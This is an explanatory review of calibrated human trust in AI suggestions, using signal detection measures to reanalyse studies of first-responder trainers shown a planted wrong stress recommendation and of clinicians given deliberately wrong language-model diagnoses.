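# Calibrated trust in AI suggestions: whether experts reject misleading advice, and how accuracy relates to perceived transparency

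## What calibrated trust means and how it is tested

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor looks at a scan, the system suggests a diagnosis, and the doctor accepts or rejects it. The suggestion may be wrong, and the doctor usually can't look up the answer at that moment. Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the system is, both overall and on the case in hand. A person who acts on calibrated trust accepts most of the good suggestions and rejects most of the bad ones.

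Lawmakers in many countries require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight works only if the overseer reliably detects the system's errors. Expertise doesn't guarantee this. In one small experiment, only 8 of 17 people who train medical first responders rejected a suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Such a result is hard to interpret, because a person can reject bad advice after seeing what is wrong with it or because they reject most advice.

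### Trust, reliance and calibration

The main concepts come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. AI researchers still use this definition most. Reliance is what the person then does, which for advice means following the suggestion or not.

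Lee and See relate trust to reliance through a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. So a high trust score on a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone followed the advice, and vice versa. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, therefore argue that trust, being subjective, should be measured with a questionnaire or an interview, while reliance can be measured from behaviour, such as how often people change their answer after seeing a suggestion.

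Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads operators to stop monitoring the machine or let its output skew their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms. Designers often overlook how rare the dangerous condition is when they set an alarm's sensitivity, and operators learn to ignore the alarm after it repeatedly goes off for no reason.

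A person over-relies on AI advice when they accept a suggestion they should have rejected, and under-relies on it when they reject one they should have accepted. Over-reliance is also commonly called "automation bias" when the person gives the system's output more weight than the other evidence they have.

Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the fit between a person's trust and the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds the capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. "Distrust" is a slightly unfortunate term, because low trust in a bad system is well calibrated. Scharowski and colleagues insist that distrust of an untrustworthy system is warranted, and that a designer who talks users out of it has harmed them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the related point that calibration depends on whether trust and reliance track what the system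 can do in the situations where people use it, not on whether average trust is high or low.

Trust that is correct on average is also not enough. Lee and See add two properties that matter a great deal to anyone who judges suggestions one at a time. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. It is poor if the system gets far worse and the user's trust barely moves. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. If a program finds fractures well and small tumours badly, a radiologist who trusts it moderately on both is about right on average, but trusts it too little on fractures and too much on small tumours.

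*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers have discussed appropriate trust since the 1980s without settling on one definition. It is easier to define in terms of behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition on which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. It found 22 studies that measured this with objective metrics, but 20 of them used novices, so evidence about experts is scarce.

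Any such test needs a ground truth, an answer that the experimenters count as correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no knowable correct answer. Asking people whether their own trust is well calibrated can't replace a ground truth. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, points out that people can misjudge their own calibration, and that only independent evidence of the system's performance can reveal how well calibrated they are.

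### Four outcomes and two measures

Suppose an experimenter has a set of cases with known answers and a system that makes right suggestions on some of them and wrong suggestions on the rest. A participant accepts or rejects each one. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Participant accepts | Participant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| Suggestion is wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision |

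Two rates summarize the table: the share of right suggestions that the participant accepts, and the share of wrong ones. The ideal is 100% and 0%. Real people fall somewhere in between, so it helps to consider how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones separately from how readily they accept suggestions in general.

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint sounds and other signals from noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists other uses, from lie detection to jury verdicts. It also describes how, in 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which colleagues found disturbing. They disagreed partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

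Under this theory, a person finds each piece of advice more or less convincing. Right suggestions seem more convincing on average, but some wrong ones seem more convincing than some right ones. The person sets a threshold and accepts every suggestion above it. Lowering the threshold means accepting more right suggestions but also more wrong ones. To accept more right suggestions and fewer wrong ones, the person must get better at telling them apart.

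The first measure, discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average right suggestion and the average wrong one on this scale of convincingness. The second, acceptance bias or c, is how far the person's threshold lies from the neutral point halfway between those averages. Nobody can observe the scale directly, but both numbers follow from the two acceptance rates:

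d′ = z(acceptance rate for right suggestions) − z(acceptance rate for wrong suggestions)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right suggestions) + z(acceptance rate for wrong suggestions)]

The z here converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the middle. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position. So 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, 90% about 1.28, and 10% about −1.28. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, which makes sense because going from 90% to 99% is a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 59%.

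A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and higher values mean that they can do so better. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting suggestions, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the measures this way. The sign of c varies across the literature, though, because some researchers treat catching an error as the event to detect, which flips the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

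### Three reviewers of the same system

In a hypothetical test, three reviewers each judge the same 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A decision counts as good if the reviewer accepts a right suggestion or rejects a wrong one.

| Reviewer | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Good decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 | extreme lean to accepting |
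| B | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| C | 48 | 2 | 66 | 1.53 | +0.51 |

Reviewer B accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones. The z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is their difference, 1.53, and c is minus half their sum, or about −0.51. Reviewer C accepts 60% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones, with z values of 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is again 1.53 but c is +0.51. B and C are equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but C needs much stronger evidence before accepting one and so rejects 32 suggestions that were right.

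Reviewer A accepts every suggestion, which requires no reading, and doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. A still makes 14 more good decisions than C because the system is right four times out of five. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct answers mixes skill with bias. Ranking the three reviewers on good decisions alone, for example, would put A above C, a careful expert.

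Overall agreement with the system is no better a measure. B accepts 80 suggestions out of 100, which is exactly the share that are right and so looks like perfect calibration. Someone who accepted 80 suggestions at random would have the same agreement rate and a d′ of zero. On average, they would accept 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and make only 68 good decisions.

The choice of suggestions also affects the result. If every suggestion were wrong, C would reject 90% and B only 60%, so C would look like the far better judge of advice, but the difference would be due entirely to acceptance bias. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, describe the same problem with exams in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalizing candidates who change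 the true statements, because marking only the errors that candidates catch rewards suspicion.

C's caution can still be the best policy, because the count of good decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and in medicine they rarely are. If accepting a wrong suggestion does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, A's harm is 100 units, B's is 48, and C's is 42, so C is the best of the three. At a ratio of four to one, B and C do equal harm. Peh and colleagues give the general rule, in which the best threshold depends on how often errors occur and what each outcome is worth. On this view, over-reliance means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one that is too strict. If both errors are equally harmful and the 80–20 mix above holds, the best c for someone with B's discrimination is about −0.9. That is more trusting than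 B is, and it would bring only about 85 good decisions. To do better than that, B would have to get better at spotting errors.

The example also leaves out the expert's own opinion, which Berger and colleagues include in their model. The person forms a judgement first, so the system's suggestion matters only when the two disagree. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time unaided and the system is right 80% of the time, with two possible answers per case and independent errors. In 100 cases, both will be right in 56, both wrong in 6, the system alone right in 24, and the reviewer alone right in 14. If A, B and C keep their old acceptance rates for suggestions that contradict them, A ends up with 80 correct answers, B with 86 and C with 83, so C now beats A. C loses far fewer correct answers by rejecting right suggestions here, because C had already reached the right answer in most of the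 cases where the system was right.

When testing calibrated trust, it helps a lot to know what participants would have answered without the system. Otherwise, as Raees and Papangelis note, agreement with a correct suggestion may only show that the person and the system reached the same answer independently.

These measures have weaknesses. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is unaffected by response bias only if convincingness follows a bell curve for both right and wrong suggestions and the two curves are equally wide. Accept-or-reject data cannot show whether these assumptions hold, and the assumption of equal widths is especially doubtful. If the widths differ, two people with the same skill but different thresholds can get different d′ values. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because their z values are infinite. When both rates are 100%, as for Reviewer A, most researchers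 set d′ to zero. A popular correction instead adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total. This gives A a d′ of about 0.5, despite A having no skill, because there were fewer wrong suggestions than right ones. A small d′ may therefore be misleading in a study with only a few wrong suggestions.

### Displayed and perceived transparency

Transparency also has two meanings that are easily confused. Displayed transparency is what the system shows about its data, reasons, confidence or limits. Perceived transparency is how open and understandable users say the system is. Rehman makes much the same distinction between whether a system's processes are visible and whether users find its reasoning understandable, and adds that users may overestimate how well they understand it. Users can find a system confusing despite its many explanations, or find it clear without any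 explanation if its answers make sense.

A system's accuracy may affect how transparent it seems without changing how much information it shows. Lee and See argue that people infer how a machine works from the performance they observe. If so, a run of sensible answers could make users feel they know how the system works, and one absurd answer could take that feeling away, even if the information on the screen stayed the same. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the display fixed, vary only how often the system is right, and ask people how transparent they find it.

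## First-responder trainers who were shown a wrong suggestion

The researchers also asked the 17 trainers of medical first responders in the experiment how much they trusted the system and how transparent they found it. Daniele Pretolesi, Olivia Zechner and colleagues first reported the results in the conference paper *Can I Trust You?* (2024). Pretolesi, Regal and colleagues reported them again in *Adaptive Realities* (2026), an article that brings together six studies from Pretolesi's doctorate.

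### How the training system works

Medical first responders are the ambulance crews and other emergency staff who reach the injured first. After a bus crash or an earthquake, there may be more casualties than they can treat, so they have to sort people by urgency, usually in a minute or less per person. Realistic rehearsals need actors, vehicles and closed roads. *NextGen Training for Medical First Responders* (2023) describes an alternative developed by the EU-funded project MED1stMR. Trainees wear headsets and body trackers and walk around a ten-by-ten-metre field, where they see a virtual crash with about 20 victims. Some victims are also physical manikins, so trainees can feel for a pulse.

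A trainer follows the session on a computer and can make it harder by adding stressors. The project's library of stressors includes a barking dog that moves around and a lost child who wanders through the site. First responders also suggested flickering lights, an approaching storm, newly arriving casualties and a patient who suddenly gets worse. The idea is to put trainees under enough pressure to learn something without overwhelming them. But the trainer is already watching several people, checking their performance and looking after their safety, which leaves little attention for picking the right stressor from a list. The AI system takes over part of that work, in five steps:

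1. Wearable sensors record the trainee's heart activity and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.
2. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, estimates the trainee's stress in windows of five seconds.
3. A recommender relates these estimates to events in the simulation and proposes a change to the scenario, such as a siren or an aggressive dog.
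4. A dashboard shows the trainer the live scene, a timeline of the trainee's stress, and the suggestion with a short reason, for example that stress is below a 70% threshold.
5. The trainer accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion, and the system logs the decision.

*AI-Supported XR Training* (2024), which introduced this version, adds that the system tries to learn which stressors affect each trainee. (XR stands for "extended reality", which covers both virtual and mixed reality.)

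It is unclear how well the stress estimate works. Pretolesi and colleagues publish no accuracy figure for it and mention that they had little data early on. People who sort casualties in a virtual tunnel also move a lot. Zechner (2024) explains in *Enhancing Mixed Reality Simulation Training Technology With Real-Time Performance Visualization* that movement adds noise to the signal, and that most research on such sensors took place in laboratories where people could not move much.

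Trainers still seem to like the stress display. Zechner describes a field trial in which 36 first responders and 4 trainers used a simpler version, which combined heart rate with heart rate variability and sorted the result into low, medium or high. A coloured circle under each trainee's avatar showed the level. All four trainers reported looking at it frequently and said they had a good overview throughout. They also asked for a way to add stressors on the spot.

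Prospective users were warier of letting the system act alone. *NextGen Training for Medical First Responders* reports that they worried that faulty signals and inaccurate baseline measurements could lead an automatic system to put too much stress on trainees. They preferred recommendations that a trainer could turn down. Pretolesi, Zechner and colleagues (2023) applied the same principle in *Human in the Loop for XR Training*, arguing that AI alone cannot replace an experienced trainer. The later experiment simulated almost exactly the failure the users had worried about, with a trainer who could stop it.

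### A dashboard designed to persuade

*Persuasive XR Training* (Pretolesi and Zechner, 2023) describes an early design of the dashboard that was meant both to inform trainers and to influence them towards the decisions that would most benefit their trainees. The design used two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, social proof and authority. Social proof usually means pointing out that other people do something, but here it meant showing trainers past data on how well a stressor or scenario had worked. Authority meant presenting the system as an expert with knowledge from many earlier sessions.

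The prototype showed the trainer a message that stress was below the optimal level and that worsening the victim's condition could solve the problem. Another panel listed elements from earlier training sessions and how much each would probably increase stress. Pretolesi and Zechner planned to evaluate how good the recommendations were, how easy the prototype was to use and how well the persuasion worked. Their plan included no deliberately bad recommendations. They insisted that the trainer make the final decision, because the best level of stress can differ between people.

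Persuasion that works equally well for good and bad suggestions changes how readily people accept suggestions, but not how well they tell good ones from bad. Past data on a siren has this problem. Even if the siren raised stress in earlier sessions, that fact holds whether the current trainee is calm or already struggling, so it doesn't help the trainer decide whether to use the siren now. The trainer needs information about this trainee at this moment, and the stress estimate is the only such information in the system's message.

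By 2026, Pretolesi and colleagues had become more cautious. They report that trainers pointed out how persuasive reasons could mislead, and that the team toned them down. Pretolesi adds that when he tested the interfaces, he was surprised by how easily plausible reasons persuaded him. Pretolesi and colleagues don't specify whether the version in the experiment still used authority or social proof, and they mention no comparison group that received suggestions without reasons. They take the result to demonstrate "the persuasive pull of AI rationales", but without such a group nobody can tell whether the trainers would have accepted the same suggestion without a reason.

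### The experiment

The participants were ten men and seven women who train medical first responders. Seven took part in Belgium, six in Spain and four in Greece. They were 30 to 55 years old and had 5 to 35 years of experience training others, with an average of 15. The participants in most such studies are novices.

The trainers first received a briefing and some time to get used to the interface. Each trainer then used the dashboard on a desktop computer while watching recordings of training sessions, in trials that lasted up to six minutes. The recordings let the researchers control when a suggestion appeared and what the stress display showed at that moment.

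According to the 2026 article, every trainer saw a neutral session and a stressful one, in varying order. In each session, the system made two suggestions for increasing the trainees' stress, for example with a siren or an aggressive dog. Both suggestions were appropriate in the neutral session, but the second one in the stressful session was wrong. The trainees were already under stress, but the researchers had made the dashboard show neutral arousal, so the system suggested stressing them further.

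After the task, the trainers filled in questionnaires about their trust in the system, its transparency, and how accurate, useful and well explained they found its suggestions. The researchers also asked the trainers whether they had noticed any manipulation of the trainees' signals, and had them give their reasons in their own words. The trainers learned about the manipulation only in the debriefing.

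Eight of the 17 trainers rejected the wrong suggestion. The researchers had expected trust and perceived transparency to fall after the misleading session, but neither did, and both stayed high overall. The trainers who rejected the suggestion tended to report lower trust than the others.

The other nine may have accepted the suggestion or modified it. The researchers logged both responses but do not report how many of the nine gave each. A trainer who swapped the aggressive dog for something milder would presumably not be counted as rejecting the suggestion.

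Pretolesi and colleagues' 2026 article does not report mean ratings for trust or transparency, how much lower trust was among the trainers who rejected the wrong suggestion, or how often trainers rejected appropriate suggestions. The abstract of *Can I Trust You?* does not give these numbers either. The rejection rate for appropriate suggestions matters most, because without it nobody can separate trainers' ability to tell appropriate suggestions from wrong ones from their general tendency to accept suggestions.

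### Two accounts of the design

Pretolesi and colleagues describe the design differently in another part of the article. In the methods section there are two conditions, the neutral session and the stressful one. In the results section there is a 2×2 design, which crosses the type of session with whether the displayed signals matched the trainees' real state. The abstract of *Can I Trust You?* also describes a 2×2 design. That would give four combinations:

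| | Display matches the trainees' state | Display contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful session | Trainees stressed, display shows stress | Trainees stressed, display shows neutral arousal |
| Neutral session | Trainees calm, display shows neutral arousal | Trainees calm, display shows stress |

The wrong suggestion belongs in the top right cell. If the trainers saw only that cell and the bottom left one, the false display always appeared with the stressful recording, so nobody can separate their effects on trust. For instance, trainers might find the system more useful in a dramatic session than in a dull one, which could raise their ratings by about as much as the wrong suggestion lowered them and leave the average unchanged. With all four cells, the researchers could compare two stressful sessions that differed only in whether the display was false.

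Pretolesi and colleagues report no results for the bottom right cell, which would be especially informative. If the system proposed a stressor there, the suggestion would suit the calm trainees but contradict the display. A trainer who goes by the display would reject it, while one who goes by the scene would accept it. A trainer who likes accepting suggestions would accept it too, but would also accept the wrong one in the stressful session. Comparing the two decisions would therefore show a good deal about what each trainer relied on.

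Both descriptions could be accurate if the display was right for one suggestion in each session and wrong for the other. Two sessions would then cover four combinations. This is only a guess, and the difference between the descriptions affects how much readers can conclude from the stable trust ratings.

### What one wrong suggestion can reveal

Eight of the 17 trainers (47%) rejected the wrong suggestion. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 72%, so the result is compatible with either a large majority of such trainers missing the error or a large majority catching it. "The majority did not reject it" is true of these 17 people but is weak evidence about trainers in general. If exactly half of all trainers would reject the suggestion, half of all random samples of 17 would still contain a majority who didn't.

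The sample does rule out a high rejection rate. If trainers would reject this suggestion 90% of the time, as the hypothetical Reviewer C did with wrong suggestions, the chance of eight or fewer rejections out of 17 would be less than one in 50,000. At 80%, it would be about one in 400. Langer and colleagues argued that human oversight works only if the overseer reliably detects errors. The trainers did not do so on this task with this suggestion, and a bigger sample would be very unlikely to change that conclusion.

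Whether they were bad at telling good suggestions from bad ones is another matter. Suppose that each trainer had tossed a coin over every suggestion. On average, 8.5 of the 17 would have rejected the wrong one, almost exactly the number who did. Or suppose that the trainers accepted nearly all the appropriate suggestions. Then 47% is a sign of real, if limited, discrimination. The table shows what the group's d′ and c would be for different acceptance rates, if everyone who did not reject the wrong suggestion accepted it:

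| Appropriate suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestion accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 0 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| 95% | 53% | 1.57 | −0.86 |

The published results fit both rows. In the top row, the trainers cannot tell appropriate suggestions from wrong ones. In the bottom row, they can do so about as well as Reviewers B and C in the earlier example, but are much more inclined to accept suggestions. If the methods section describes the design correctly and the planted suggestion was the only wrong one, the researchers should also have 51 decisions about appropriate suggestions (three for each trainer). Comparing these with the 17 decisions about the wrong suggestion would be enough to show which row describes the trainers.

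The experiment cannot measure how well an individual trainer tells right suggestions from wrong ones, even if the missing numbers were known. Each trainer saw only one wrong suggestion, so their acceptance rate for wrong suggestions is either 0% or 100%, and one careless click could change it from one to the other. Of the 17 trainers, the eight who rejected the suggestion are therefore not necessarily better judges than the nine who accepted it. Some of the eight may have rejected it for a reason unrelated to the false display.

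One such reason is that the wrong suggestion came second in its session. A trainer who had just added a siren might turn down the dog because one extra stressor seemed like enough. The neutral session also had a second suggestion, which was appropriate. If trainers rejected that one nearly as often, reluctance to add a second stressor would be the likelier explanation. It would also help to know the trainers' own reasons and whether they had noticed the manipulation. The researchers asked about both but do not report the answers in the article.

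### Why trust may not have fallen

The researchers presented only descriptive statistics and acknowledged that 17 people were too few for robust tests. If the wrong suggestion lowered trust by half a standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect, a standard test comparing each trainer's two ratings would detect the fall only about half of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would require 34 trainers. The trust ratings therefore can't rule out a moderate fall.

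There is also good reason to expect only a small drop in trust. Trainers who didn't notice the error had no reason to lose trust, and all of them rated the system before the researchers told them about the manipulation. If trust fell by one point on a seven-point scale among the eight who rejected the suggestion and stayed the same among the other nine, the group average would drop by less than half a point. The stable average may therefore add little to what the rejections already showed.

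It is also unclear how far trust should have fallen. According to the methods section, the system made four suggestions, and only the planted wrong one gave the trainers a clear reason to complain. A trainer with perfectly calibrated trust might lower their rating a little for that error, or a lot if they concluded that the system's sensors were unreliable. The researchers compared ratings between sessions but set no standard for the right amount of trust, so the results cannot show whether anyone's trust was well calibrated.

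The researchers expected perceived transparency to fall along with trust in the misleading session, although both sessions offered the same kinds of information, including a stress estimate and a reason for each suggestion. A trainer who missed the error would have seen a display showing neutral arousal, an explanation that cited it and a suggestion that followed from it. Most people would consider that system fairly transparent. The explanation accurately reflected the system's reasoning, but it could not reveal that the input was false.

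The most interesting result is that trainers who rejected the wrong suggestion reported lower trust, but it is fragile because it compares eight people with at most nine others. With groups this small, average trust would have to differ by roughly one and a half standard deviations for a test to detect the difference four times out of five. Pretolesi and colleagues write only that rejecters "tended" to report lower trust.

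If the difference is real, there are at least three possible explanations. A trainer may have noticed that the display was wrong, rejected the suggestion and therefore lost trust. This would be calibrated trust, and Pretolesi and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they write of "sensitivity among accurate rejectors". A trainer may instead have distrusted the system from the start and rejected the suggestion for that reason, without noticing a specific fault. Lee and See's sequence, in which trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, would predict this. Or some trainers may have had more experience with unreliable sensors, which made them both less trusting and quicker to spot the mismatch.

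A trust questionnaire before the first session would help separate these explanations. The varied session order allows a rougher check. Some trainers saw the neutral session first, so if they rated the system after each session, their first rating came before the wrong suggestion. If those among them who later rejected the suggestion already trusted the system less, the wrong suggestion cannot have caused the difference. But only eight trainers rejected it, so this check would probably involve about four people.

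### Over-reliance or reasonable deference

Pretolesi and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of potential over-reliance, and there is a strong case for that. Judging how a trainee copes with pressure is a large part of a trainer's job, and these trainers had done it for 15 years on average. They could see and hear people under stress, and if they believed a neutral display instead, that was automation bias. Users of this platform had also named faulty signals as a reason to keep a human in charge, so at least some of the trainers should have known that a sensor error was possible.

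Alternatively, the trainers may have reasonably deferred to an instrument. Adding a stressor would have been sensible advice if the trainees really had been calm, but the researchers had introduced an error into the sensor reading. People use sensors because appearances can mislead. An experienced paramedic may shout and run while feeling calm, and another may look composed with a racing heart. A trainer who sees an agitated trainee and a neutral reading therefore has to decide which to believe.

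Whether a trainer should follow the sensor depends on how accurate they believe it is. Suppose a trainer, going by the recording alone, thinks there is an 80% chance that the trainee is stressed, and the display then shows neutral arousal. If the trainer believes the sensor is right 90% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to how the trainee looks, the chance of stress drops to about 31%, and adding a siren is reasonable. If the trainer believes the sensor is right only 70% of the time, the chance is still 63%, and the siren is a bad idea. Two equally skilled trainers could therefore see the same thing and make opposite decisions because they have different opinions of heart-rate sensors. The article includes no accuracy figure for the stress estimate, so it is hard to fault either of them.

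Trainers also had reason to think that others knew more about measuring stress. When Zechner and her colleagues asked first responders and trainers which biological signals the platform should use, the participants made some suggestions but preferred to follow the state of the art because they were not experts in the field. False readings can be hard for people to spot even when the readings are about their own bodies. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026), a review of systems that sense and display emotions, describes a study in which people heard false audio feedback about their own heart rate and most did not notice except in the most extreme cases.

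That comparison is limited because people in the heart-rate study had to check the feedback against a vague bodily feeling, whereas the trainers could check the display against visible behaviour they had spent years learning to read. The size of the mismatch also matters. A trainer would probably miss a slightly low reading, but a neutral reading beside someone in obvious distress should be easier to catch. Pretolesi and colleagues do not describe how stressed the people in the recording looked, which is probably the most useful detail for choosing between the two explanations.

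The nine trainers may have accepted the suggestion for different reasons. Some may have noticed the conflict and trusted the sensor, while others may have found the suggestion's reason plausible and never compared it with the scene. Only the second group would have been careless, but the accept button records the same decision for both. Their written reasons might distinguish the two groups.

The explanations also call for different remedies. If trainers weren't looking at the scene, the interface should get them to look, for instance by asking them to estimate the trainee's stress before it shows the system's estimate. If they looked and then deferred to the system, they need to know how far they can trust its reading. After the experiment, Pretolesi and colleagues placed indicators of confidence and data quality near the accept button. Such indicators should help when a loose electrode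 produces a noisy signal, but they would not have helped with the false reading in the experiment, which looked clean. The researchers do not report repeating the experiment with the new design.

The platform's designers rely on the trainer's approval to keep a faulty reading from doing harm, and this safeguard failed about half the time. Deference may excuse a trainer who approved the siren, but the effect on a trainee in a real session would be the same. If trainers judge the trainee using the same sensor as the system, they are not an independent check on that sensor.

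### Whether raising the stress was wrong

All of this assumes that the suggestion was wrong. In many experiments on AI advice, the ground truth comes from a laboratory test or a later diagnosis, but here it comes from the teaching principle that a trainer should not put more pressure on people who are already stressed. The principle is sensible in general, but it does not give a single right answer in every case.

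The project's own papers explain why. Pretolesi and Zechner write that the optimal stress level is challenging to find and can differ between individuals, and *NextGen Training for Medical First Responders* makes the same point. A beginner struggling to sort casualties probably needs less noise. A veteran preparing for a terrorist attack might benefit from a siren at a difficult moment, because responders in a real disaster have to work under that kind of stress. The right decision depends on the trainee's experience and the purpose of the exercise. In a live session the trainer would normally know both, or could ask the trainee over the radio. It is unclear how much of this the trainers learned from a recording.

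The stakes were also lower, because accepting a suggestion during a recording could not hurt anyone, whereas in a live session it might push a trainee too far. A trainer who thought a siren was probably a mistake might accept it in an experiment out of curiosity or politeness, but reject it when a trainee's well-being depended on the decision. However, trainers in live sessions have far more to do than watch one screen, so they might check suggestions less carefully. The recordings could therefore have made the trainers look either worse or better at judging suggestions than they would be at work.

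The first suggestion in the stressful session was also to increase the stress, but Pretolesi and colleagues describe only the second as deliberately incorrect. Perhaps the trainees' stress had not yet built up when the first one appeared. If so, the right response changed from accepting to rejecting the suggestion within a session of at most six minutes, and a trainer who was a little slow to change their mind would have counted as over-reliant.

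The researchers could check the ground truth by showing the same recordings to other trainers, without a stress display or suggestions, and asking whether they would add a stressor at that point. If almost none would, the suggestion was wrong by the profession's own standard, and the system misled as many as nine trainers. But if a third would, about six of the 17 trainers could have been expected to add the stressor unprompted, and the system would account for only about three of the nine decisions. Pretolesi and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

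## Clinicians who were given wrong diagnoses by a language model

Pretolesi and colleagues did not report how often their trainers accepted appropriate suggestions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) reported how often 68 clinicians accepted both right and wrong advice from a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones.

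### Twenty-one fictional patients

Of the 113 people who took part through a paid online survey panel, 68 met the criteria for eligibility and completeness. This sample consisted of 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Participants reported their own professions, and the researchers did not check licences.

Each participant read 21 short written cases about fictional adults with common complaints, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft the material, with a 2010 medical textbook as its reference. They then compared the diagnoses with the book, and one physician reviewed and approved everything.

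The researchers randomly assigned 34 participants to each of two series of vignettes, A and B. Both series began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones, but the order differed after that. Participants had 45 seconds per case in series B and no time limit in series A.

For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation. On the same screen, they then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. They also rated how hard the case would be to diagnose without AI. After these ratings, they learned whether the recommendation was right. They gained 10 points for a good decision and lost 10 for a bad one.

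Nurses don't ordinarily make primary care diagnoses on their own, so some participants may have known too little to check the advice. The system was also right only 48% of the time, which participants could have worked out from the feedback.

### How well they told right from wrong

Choudhury and colleagues do not calculate discrimination (d′) or acceptance bias (c), but both follow from their counts. Fifty decisions in series B are missing, and the results depend somewhat on how one treats them:

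| Decisions counted | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both series, missing decisions as rejections | 568 of 680 (83.5%) | 374 of 748 (50.0%) | 0.98 | −0.49 |
| Both series, missing decisions left out | 568 of 654 (86.9%) | 374 of 724 (51.7%) | 1.08 | −0.58 |
| Series A (none missing) | 288 of 340 (84.7%) | 185 of 374 (49.5%) | 1.04 | −0.51 |
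| Series B, missing decisions as rejections | 280 of 340 (82.4%) | 189 of 374 (50.5%) | 0.92 | −0.47 |
| Series B, missing decisions left out | 280 of 314 (89.2%) | 189 of 350 (54.0%) | 1.14 | −0.67 |

As a group, the clinicians could tell right recommendations from wrong ones, though not very well. They leaned towards accepting them about as much as the hypothetical Reviewer B, whose d′ was 1.53. They accepted 66% of all recommendations from a system that was right 48% of the time, even though they got feedback after every case.

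This leniency had only a small effect on the result. With slightly more wrong recommendations than right ones and equal penalties for both errors, the best threshold (c) for someone with a d′ of 0.98 is about +0.10. Moving to that threshold would have raised the share of good decisions from 66% to about 69%, which is less than one extra good decision per participant. Participants made most of their bad decisions because they could not tell which recommendations were wrong.

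The researchers counted the 50 missing decisions as rejections because they assumed that anyone who trusted a recommendation enough to act on it would have accepted it in time. They acknowledge that this rule is debatable. Leaving the missing decisions out lowers the share of right recommendations that participants rejected from 16.5% to 13.1%. It also makes discrimination look slightly better in series B than in series A, instead of slightly worse. The participants completed all the trust and difficulty ratings for those 50 cases, so they can't simply have run out of time before answering anything. Their trust ratings would be a better guide to which way they were leaning than the assumption that they would all have rejected the recommendation.

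Pooling all the decisions also hides differences between people. If every participant accepted about half of the wrong recommendations, the total would be the same as if 34 participants accepted all of them and 34 accepted none. These situations call for different responses, since in the second, half the staff would need no help spotting errors.

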